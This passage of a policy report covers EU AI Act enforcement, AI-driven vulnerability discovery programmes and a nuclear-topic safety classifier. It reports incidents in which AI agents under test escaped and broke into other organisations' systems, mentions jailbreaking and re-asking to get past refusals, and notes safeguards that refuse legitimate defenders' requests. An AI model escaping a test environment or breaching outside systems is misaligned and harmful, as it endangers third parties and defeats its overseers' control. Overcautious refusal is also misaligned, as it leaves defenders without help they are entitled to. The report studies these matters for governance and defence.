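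At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the June executive order. That threat gives developers a strong reason to join a framework that Trump had presented as voluntary. But cooperating does not protect them, since Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before release and the order still took the model offline three days after launch.

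## The European Union's legal powers over frontier models

The European Union can legally require developers to answer its questions and open their models to inspection, which neither the British nor the American testing centre can do. These powers come from the AI Act, adopted in June 2024. Article 2 applies the Act to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for these models through its AI Office.

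### Which models face the strictest rules

The Act has basic rules for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of part of the law, defines this as a risk that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities and can spread widely, either because the model reaches much of the European market or because it could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

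Nobody can fully measure a model's systemic risk before it is in use, so the EU's AI Act starts from computing power. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would reach that threshold in about 11.6 days (10^25 ÷ 10^19 = 10^6 seconds). The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* gives a threshold one-hundredth as high, 10^23 operations, for treating a model that generates language as general-purpose.

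The computing threshold is easy to apply because a developer knows how much computing it used before anyone has tested the model. But the amount of computing doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. Distillation from a stronger model, for example, can give a model dangerous abilities with much less computing. The European Commission can therefore change the threshold, which was under review in 2026. It can also designate a model below the threshold based on the model's number of users, the tools it can reach or tests of its abilities.

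### The duties and the Code of Practice

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give technical information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must test the model by recognised methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks of developing, selling or using it. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and protect the model, and the buildings and machines that house it, against cyber attack and theft.

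The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the harms of concern, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber attacks and loss of control over AI. AISI and its American counterpart test for largely the same dangers. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), developers that publish a model's weights must still meet the duties on systemic risk.

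Developers cannot tell from phrases such as "recognised methods" how much testing is enough. Independent experts therefore wrote a Code of Practice, which the EU published on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, and its safety and security chapter applies only to those with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show the Commission that it meets them by "alternative adequate means".

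The Code sets specific terms that outsiders can check, such as 20 business days for most evaluations. Breaking a commitment in the Code does not automatically breach the Act, but the Commission must take those commitments into account when it sets a fine.

### What changed on 2 August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with a longer transition for models already on sale, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, inspect models, order changes and impose fines.

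The Commission would normally begin by asking a developer for information. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it request safety documents and anything else it needs to check that the developer obeys the Act. The Commission must say why it wants the information, set a deadline and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers.

If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office conduct its own evaluation of the model after consulting a board of member states. The Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since 10 August, specifies what access the Office can require. This includes the weights, the source code and the computers that run the model, and can exceed the access that the developer's own employees have. On paper, this is deeper access than most outside testers have had. The Office can also make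 the developer switch off any logging of the tests, so that the company cannot collect the test questions for training.

The Commission can then use Article 93 to ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw or recall it. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. In urgent cases it can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do so only if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act.

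A developer that ignores any of this risks a fine, which Article 101 caps at 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. Below a turnover of €500 million the €15 million limit applies, which for a start-up with a turnover of €50 million would be 30% of a year's sales. Because the calculation uses the previous year's turnover, a company under the 3% limit that has since doubled its turnover would pay at most 1.5% of its current turnover.

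These are maximums, and a fine must be proportionate to the offence. Before imposing one, the Commission must give the developer its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to answer them. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Anthropic had no such opportunity to respond before Lutnick's order in June.

### Why the national-security exclusion does not cover public models

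The Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (*Article 2*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). EU governments regard national security as their own responsibility and did not want the Commission inspecting their armies or intelligence services.

Whether the Act applies depends on the system's purpose, whatever kind of harm it might cause. Under Recital 24, one of the law's explanatory notes, a company that sells the same model to the public and to the Polish army still has duties under the Act because of its civilian sales. Only the army's use is exempt. The company must still find out whether the model helps people attack power stations, even though protecting power stations is partly a matter of national security. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes threats to public security, so developers' duties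 plainly cover such dangers.

The boundary is less clear for products that only security bodies buy. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou points out that European courts define national security and public security in similar terms, and that terrorism and cyber attacks can fall under both. The Act covers a police force's system but may not cover an intelligence agency's. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that the general exception for national security applies only to purely governmental activity. Vogiatzoglou thinks the Act may conflict with this ruling because it extends its exclusion to private companies. A developer could therefore argue that the Commission may not inspect a separate version made for defence ministries, but the Act would still cover the version on public sale.

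### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A law firm's article on Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* already reported the requests on 26 August.

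One set of questions went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not name the developers. The questions covered how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, what they do with outsiders' safety advice, and how they monitor a model after release. A second set, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. Some later reports gave 30 as the number of companies that received the safety questions.

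These first requests were less clearly binding than most reports suggest. Mondaq calls them legally binding, and Article 91 says that a developer "shall supply" the information. But they were titled "Simple request for information", and according to Euractiv, a company that does not reply gets a second request and can be fined for silence only if it ignores that one too. A false answer, however, can lead to a fine even on the first request.

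In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which agents under test had broken into other organisations' systems. On 6 November it sent both companies more specific questions. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had answered the earlier request and had reported incidents as the Act requires. She still did not know how many incidents there had been or which had affected Europe, and the Commission had learned of some from the press.

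The companies may have a good legal defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Act does not apply during testing but begins to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. Article 55 gives this reading some support because it requires developers to assess risks that come from a model's development. But the article applies only to models already within the Act's scope, so it does not settle whether the Act covers an unreleased model.

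In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced a breach or a fine.

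### Models that only American partners could use

The Act covers models on the EU market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. A developer that gives a model only to organisations in the United States therefore generally has no obligations to the Commission for that model. When Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations in late June, the EU could read what Anthropic and outside testers published but could not require a test of its own. It had no enforcement powers until August in any case, and it had already lost the voluntary access that Anthropic offered in early June.

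The Commission might since have learned a lot about Mythos 5 by testing Fable 5, which shares its underlying model. As long as Anthropic sells Fable 5 in Europe, the Commission can ask for the weights and test them without the safeguards. By December it had not announced any such test. This approach fails if a developer keeps the whole model in America, as Anthropic reportedly did with Mythos 5.1, unless a closely related model is on sale in Europe.

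The European Commission could also argue that a restricted model is on the European market after all. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that a model can count as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An exception for some purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk. If a company used a restricted model to help run a service for Europeans, the Commission could therefore claim that the Act applied, though the company would probably contest this.

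Neither approach would reveal what the American partners had found. These partners may use a restricted model to find flaws in software that European hospitals also run, and the AI Act does not require them to tell anyone in Europe.

### Whether a legal duty works better than goodwill

In Britain, developers give AISI access to their models voluntarily, so it can lose access to a model if the developer or the White House changes its mind. The AI Act makes refusing access expensive for any company that wants to keep selling in Europe. The Act also lets the Commission choose what to inspect, whereas AISI tests the version the developer sends.

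The Commission still prefers cooperation. An official told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers (*Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*), and Virkkunen said some had not received the August request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. The new powers matter mainly when that contact breaks down. They could also provoke Washington, since Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. The EU has shown it will accept some of that risk. In July the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

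Delay is a serious weakness. By 4 December, 102 days after its first requests, the Commission was still asking questions and reading answers. At the pace of progress AISI has measured on cyber tasks, a model could stop being representative of the frontier before the Commission finished investigating it. Interim measures could be much faster, but the Commission has not announced any. Its inspection powers also mostly concern models that are already on sale, whereas AISI often sees models before release.

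The Commission also needs people who can use the access it demands. It has a panel of 60 outside experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. In August it was advertising 40 contract posts in two AI Office units, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, and by September it was building its own secure test environments. AISI already had more than 100 technical staff. The Commission can hire independent evaluators, but it must consider any contracts they had with developers in the previous 12 months. That safeguard is sensible, but many of the best testers learned their work through such contracts. Better staff would not solve every problem, because developers cannot report what they have not noticed, and Virkkunen said that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

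Expertise that depends on state secrets is harder for the Commission to obtain. The implementing regulation requires outside experts to protect confidential information but does not mention security clearance, which an evaluator may need for questions about nuclear weapons. France, the only EU country with nuclear weapons, could lend the Commission cleared specialists, but the Commission cannot order it to, because the AI Act leaves national security to member states.

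## Finding software flaws before attackers do: the AI Cyber Challenge and Project Glasswing

The US government ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a public contest for AI systems that both find and repair software flaws. Later, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic began sharing its Mythos models with selected organisations so that they could repair important software before attackers found the same flaws. The model found flaws in open-source software much faster than its maintainers could repair them, which reduced the value of the head start over attackers.

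### From a suspected flaw to an installed patch

Defenders and attackers both start by searching a program for faults, either by reading its code or by feeding it unusual inputs until it malfunctions. They then have to prove that a fault is real, usually with an input that makes the program crash or gives them control of it. The maintainer, the person or team responsible for the program, uses that input to reproduce and repair the fault, while an attacker can develop it into a break-in.

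For example, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. It also wrote an attack that could make a fake banking website look genuine, according to Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

An attacker needs only one flaw that stays unpatched long enough to use, but for a defender, finding a flaw is just the first step. The finder has to rule out false alarms and flaws that somebody has already reported, then tell the maintainer privately. By convention, the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The maintainer has to write a patch that fixes the flaw without breaking anything else, and everyone who uses the program has to install it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what the maintainer changed,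 so a patch also helps them attack anyone who has not yet installed it.

### DARPA's contest

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a government health research agency. Teams built cyber reasoning systems, which find and patch software flaws without human help. *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, explains that the systems used language models and worked on real open-source projects written in C and Java.

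The organisers planted flaws in copies of these projects. Nobody knows how many flaws an ordinary program contains, but the judges could count how many of the planted ones the systems missed. However, planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than those programmers make by accident.

In the August 2024 semifinal, DARPA (2024) tested nearly 40 systems on five software projects, including the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. Together they found 22 planted flaws and patched 15. In the final a year later, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code. They found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

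DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the total to 63, so older reports give lower percentages. In its corrected text, DARPA also says that the teams patched 68% of the flaws they found, but they patched 43 of the 54 they found, or 80%. The 68% figure is the share of all 63 flaws. These results count a flaw if any of the seven systems found it, so they overstate what a user could expect from one system.

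The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java projects and six in C projects. Maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the six. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 11 patches for real flaws, all in Java. The lack of patches for real C flaws was a serious limitation, because much of the software that other programs depend on, including the Linux kernel, is written mainly in C.

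DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared it with the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a task was one successful submission, which could be a proof, a patch or an assessment of somebody else's bug report. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models in the final, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. That overstates the cost per flaw for a single team, because seven teams were doing the same work and they also found real flaws. Neither figure includes the cost of the two years spent building the systems.

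Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize. All seven teams agreed to release their systems as open source, and four did so on the day of the results. Attackers can download the systems too, so DARPA's approach gave defenders no exclusive lead, but it let a hospital or a volunteer use them without asking a company for permission.

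The scores are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have released much stronger models since. Theori, which came third, relied mostly on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. After the competition, DARPA offered the finalists another $1.4 million to find and fix flaws in important software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that they had found 83 by March 2026. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since Mozilla's engineers were working on their own code and DARPA paid at most $10,000 per project. But Mozilla had found less than a tenth as many with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier, which suggests that much of the difference came from the new model.

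### Who received Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's launch page, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists 11 partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups.

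The launch page gives three examples of flaws the model had found. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone remotely crash a computer running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The third was a set of flaws in the Linux kernel, which the model combined to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. Maintainers had patched all of these before Anthropic described them.

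Anthropic kept the model from the public because it did not think its safeguards could stop people from using the model for attacks. The software developer Simon Willison supported the restriction on the day Project Glasswing launched, in a post titled *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). On 22 May, Anthropic said that no company had strong enough safeguards for such models. It released Fable 5, which has similar abilities and is protected by new classifiers, 18 days later.

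Anthropic said that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws and rated 400 of them high or critical. Outsiders cannot check the total because most of the partners' findings are private.

### What happened to the flaws

The public can learn more about open-source software, which Anthropic searched itself and for which it publishes running totals. The May totals given here for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the May figure for possible flaws comes from Anthropic's progress report. The November totals come from Anthropic (2026).

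| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 94% as real. The model was worse at judging how serious a flaw was. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 flaws that it rated high or critical, and they agreed with that rating for only 62%.

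Human review delayed the reports. The firms had reviewed about one-sixth of the possible flaws by November, and Anthropic said many confirmed flaws were still waiting to be reported because nobody had time to do it. It sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them.

Patching was even slower. Between the two dates, reported flaws rose by about 21 a day and known patches by about three, so the backlog of unpatched flaws tripled. In May, several maintainers told Anthropic they were badly short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Many of them are volunteers who were already receiving large numbers of worthless AI-written reports.

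The true backlog may be smaller. Anthropic can miss patches that maintainers release without announcing them, and some unchecked reports may be false alarms or describe faults not worth fixing. Anthropic also removed many duplicates before the November count (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026), so the May count probably contains duplicates. But even a patch on Anthropic's list may not have reached the computers that need it.

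Anthropic publishes a ledger that lets outsiders check some of its claims later. For each flaw it posts a hash, a short code computed from the full description, while keeping the description secret. Once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text has not changed. In the ledger's first weeks, the security company VulnCheck found only 27 fixed flaws on it, although Anthropic had claimed 88 public advisories. A FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had already publicised was also missing. By November Anthropic's site listed that flaw and dozens of others. The ledger can show that Anthropic had a description at a given time, but readers still have to examine the flaw to judge how much it matters.

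### What a head start is worth

The value of early access depends on how many flaws defenders can fix before attackers get an equally good model. Suppose defenders know of N flaws at the start and fix half of the remaining flaws every h days. After a lead of L days, N × 2^(-L/h) flaws remain. With 1,000 flaws and a 90-day lead, 125 remain if h is 30 and 500 if h is 90.

The calculation assumes that defenders know every flaw on the first day and find no more. It also assumes that each flaw is equally likely to be fixed on any given day, whereas maintainers tend to fix the easy and urgent ones first and take longer over the rest. It counts a flaw as fixed only when every user has installed the patch. It assumes that attackers have no comparable model until day L and then find the same flaws.

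AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is the best available guide to L. It puts the lag of the leading open-weight models at four months on short cyber tasks and seven months on simulated networks. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it used fewer tests. An attacker who waits for an open model also saves money. AISI estimated that a full attempt on its simulated company network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got round this by asking again.

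The lag may be different for Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large advance. According to The Decoder, the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench in late July, 107 days after Glasswing launched, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Defenders with a top American model therefore still had a lead. However, attackers can catch up sooner if they jailbreak a closed model. Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after Glasswing launched, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on some of AISI's tests before that.

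Anthropic's totals give a rough estimate of h for open-source software. If all 629 patches known in November were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those flaws (61%) still had no known patch 164 days later, which gives an h of about 227 days. The real figure would be higher if some patches were for later reports, and lower if Anthropic missed many patches or many reports did not need one. The table shows how many of 1,000 flaws would remain.

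| Time to fix half | 90-day lead | Four-month lead (120 days) | Seven-month lead (210 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 125 | 63 | 8 |
| 90 days | 500 | 397 | 198 |
| 227 days | 760 | 693 | 527 |

If maintainers patched flaws at the same pace as those Anthropic reported in open-source software, more than half would still be open after the longest lead. Anthropic said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, but that average probably leaves out all the flaws still waiting for a patch. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

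Continuing discoveries make the problem worse. If 21 new reports arrive every day, the backlog eventually settles at 21 × h / ln 2, however long the lead lasts. That is about 900 open flaws if h is 30 days and about 6,900 if h is 227 days. Faster patching is therefore more worthwhile than a longer lead, and easier to arrange, because the length of the lead depends partly on what rival developers release.

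Software owners who can change their own code benefit much more from early access. Mozilla shipped fixes for the 271 Firefox flaws about seven weeks before Anthropic released a comparable model to the public. Corporate customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning code, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7. That model was publicly available, so attackers could have looked for many of the same flaws without access to Mythos Preview. Restricting Mythos Preview helped protect software only from attacks on flaws that weaker models could not find or exploit.

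### Daybreak and the limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved defenders models with fewer restrictions. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two levels of access introduced in August. Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters from OpenAI's general models for work such as reviewing code and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security research, including GPT-5.6-Cyber.

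The two levels differ greatly on requests for advanced attack techniques. In OpenAI's own test, the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of such requests. The Blue version completed 2.0%, because the model itself still refused after OpenAI removed the filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which Red users get, completed 95.0%. That model would be very useful to a criminal, and OpenAI relies on identity checks, monitoring and legal promises to keep criminals out. Since 1 September, OpenAI has also required individual users of both levels to log in with a physical security key.

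However, the specialised model scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributes this to the model sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports. An overloaded maintainer then has to work out whatever the report leaves out.

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra differently from how Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's broad release on 3 September and placed it at the Critical level for cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers, and that Daybreak Blue users would get them later. The public could use the rest of the model immediately, but this also meant that many more people could look for ways around the safeguards. Anthropic had already moved to a similar arrangement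 in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Such safeguards also block legitimate work. By August, frontier models were often refusing requests from many defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI expected Astra to block more legitimate work at launch than the company intended in the long run. A defender outside the programmes may therefore get less help from a new American model than an attacker gets from an open model that rarely refuses.

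Through Patch the Planet, OpenAI also sends engineers from Trail of Bits, which came second in DARPA's contest, to help with repairs in projects such as Python and the download tool cURL. According to TestingCatalog, the engineers remove duplicates, correct severity ratings and write patches before maintainers see the final work. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports that by early November the programme had identified 1,885 issues in 65 projects and produced 661 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 458.

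The accepted patches amount to 24% of OpenAI's issues, while 12% of Anthropic's reports had a known patch. The two companies count different things, since some of OpenAI's issues were still awaiting confirmation and an accepted patch may not yet be in a released version. The projects OpenAI worked with had also volunteered, so their maintainers may have had more time. Still, a tested patch plausibly saves a maintainer more work than a report does.

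### Who counts as a defender

Anthropic had good reason to choose mostly large companies as its first partners in Project Glasswing, since a fix by Microsoft or Apple protects hundreds of millions of people. But the partners also included Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products and gained early experience with a model that smaller competitors could not use.

CyberScoop reported that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in 15 countries to Project Glasswing in June. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That condition reduces the risk of theft, but it favours organisations that already have good security over those that need the most help. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for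 access, but a local water company is unlikely to have a lobbyist.

Outsiders cannot always search for flaws on behalf of those left out. Anthropic searches closed-source software only with appropriate authorisation, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. If the maker of a water pump's control software never authorises a search, the companies that use the pump have to wait for somebody else to find the software's flaws.

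The developers have since tried to reach smaller organisations. In September OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access and began a pilot to train state and local defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* sets a six-month target for using the money and gives priority to American water and power companies, local governments and smaller banks. OpenAI also offered Daybreak Blue at half price to every verified government body in the United States.

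Most of this help is access to OpenAI's own products, so the $1 billion does not measure how many repairs it will pay for. Even after a model finds a flaw, a small utility may have to wait for a supplier to fix the equipment. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees sales of defensive security as critical to its revenue, so the company that decides who gets the strongest tools also hopes to sell them. That is a reason to want published criteria and a way to appeal its choices, though it does not make those choices wrong.

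### How restricted access could leak

Wider access helps more defenders but gives thieves more targets. If, for illustration, each partner had an independent 1% chance of letting an outsider use the model in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. Good security could make the risk for each partner much lower. US officials had already worried that one Glasswing partner was too closely linked to China.

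The damage would depend on what leaked. Partners use Mythos over the internet, while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic or its cloud suppliers control. Anthropic could therefore cancel a stolen login, but it could not recall stolen weights. Attackers could use a stolen list of unpatched flaws even without an AI model, and both Anthropic and its partners hold such lists.

In August Anthropic began offering some users the results of Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the model in the background and return only a specific result, such as a suggested patch. The user cannot ask the model to write an attack. A hospital could benefit through a product it already buys, without passing the checks for direct access.

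This arrangement is safer for code that only its owner uses than for shared code. Claude Security, for example, describes the flaws it finds and suggests patches. Anthropic intends the tool for code that the customer owns, but most companies build their products partly from open-source components. A flaw in one of those components may also exist in thousands of other products, where a dishonest customer could exploit it instead of reporting it.

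Anthropic also widened direct access on 6 October, when it opened a verification programme with three levels of access, through which security teams can apply to use models including Mythos 5.1. At that point, open-source maintainers still had thousands of reports from earlier models to deal with. In August Anthropic had set aside $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help maintainers, but credits cannot directly pay volunteers for the hours they spend reviewing patches.

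## Keeping weapons help out of chatbots: a nuclear classifier, a chemistry benchmark and a covert audit

A developer that wants its chatbot to withhold help with nuclear weapons must know which answers would help, but much of that knowledge is secret. The government agencies that hold the secrets do not run the chatbots or see what customers ask. A developer can check whether a software attack works by trying it on a test machine, but it cannot safely do the same with a bomb or a biological virus, so it needs experts to tell it which answers are dangerous.

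Much of the dangerous knowledge in chemistry and biology is already in textbooks and journals, so secrecy is less of an obstacle there. But a scientist doing legitimate research may ask the same question as someone planning a poisoning.

### Warning signs that officials could share

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. For a year, its staff tried to get dangerous answers from the models in a secure environment. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported on 21 August 2025 that the NNSA and Anthropic had built a classifier to distinguish a scientist's questions about reactors from a spy's questions about weapons.

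According to Anthropic, NNSA officials drew on their tests to compile a set of indicators that help distinguish conversations about developing weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The officials could not share a list of dangerous facts, because it would have revealed the secrets, so they wrote the indicators at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. The staff then used the indicators to build a classifier that works on conversations in real time.

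Anthropic also had to let the government test the classifier without showing it users' conversations. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate more than 300 artificial ones, some about weapons and others harmless. Anthropic ran the classifier on them, the NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the process. This also let Anthropic build the classifier without learning the nuclear secrets.

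The classifier checks only for signs that officials were able to share, so it may miss the most telling sign of a serious weapons project if that sign is secret. The NNSA could look for such gaps by testing the finished classifier on secret questions in a secure building, but Anthropic's account does not describe such a test.

### What zero false alarms can prove

The classifier detected 94.8% of the artificial prompts about weapons, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Anthropic concluded that it would probably not flag legitimate teaching, medical work or research, but the test was too small to give much confidence in that conclusion.

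Anthropic did not say how many of the prompts were harmless, but its percentages give a good estimate. The classifier's only mistakes were missed weapons prompts, so the 3.8% of all prompts that it mislabelled are the same prompts as the 5.2% of weapons prompts that it missed. Weapons prompts therefore made up about 73% of the test (0.038 ÷ 0.052). In a test of 300 prompts, that means about 220 weapons prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only about 80 harmless ones.

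If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n harmless tests is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so statisticians use 3/n as the upper limit of the rate, with 95% confidence. With 80 harmless prompts the limit is 3.75%, so the test cannot rule out as many as 37,500 false alarms per million harmless conversations like the ones tested. Only harmless prompts count towards n, because a prompt about weapons cannot produce a false alarm. Counting all 300 prompts would wrongly lower the limit to 10,000 per million.

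The true rate of false alarms may be far lower, and most people's conversations don't involve nuclear subjects, so they would be unlikely to trigger the classifier. But to show that the rate is below one in 10,000, Anthropic would need to test about 30,000 harmless prompts without an error. It also adjusted the classifier between rounds of testing and did not say whether the final figures came from new prompts. If they came from prompts used for the adjustments, they probably overstate the classifier's accuracy.

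When real cases are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose that in 100 of a million conversations about nuclear topics, the user wants help with a weapon, and that the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would catch about 95 of the 100 but also flag about 1,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than one flag in ten would be right. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such a tool, because a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate on the same conversations. The 96% accuracy reported in headlines depended on a test in which nearly three-quarters of the prompts were about weapons.

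Anthropic began using the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic, where it soon raised false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Another Anthropic tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, used the extra context to identify them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who were trying to get dangerous answers and did not know it was running. That was a fairer test than the artificial prompts, but Anthropic did not publish the number of flags or describe catching anyone outside the company who wanted a weapon.

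How many false alarms a developer can accept depends on what happens after a flag. A harmless user may never notice a flag that only leads to a second check, but a false alarm makes the chatbot less useful to them if it blocks the answer or passes the question to a weaker model, as Anthropic's stricter Fable 5 classifier did in 2026.

Anthropic offered to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. Wider use would stop people from taking the same question to another company's chatbot. It would not help with open-weight models, because their users can leave the classifier out.

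### Chemistry questions with two uses

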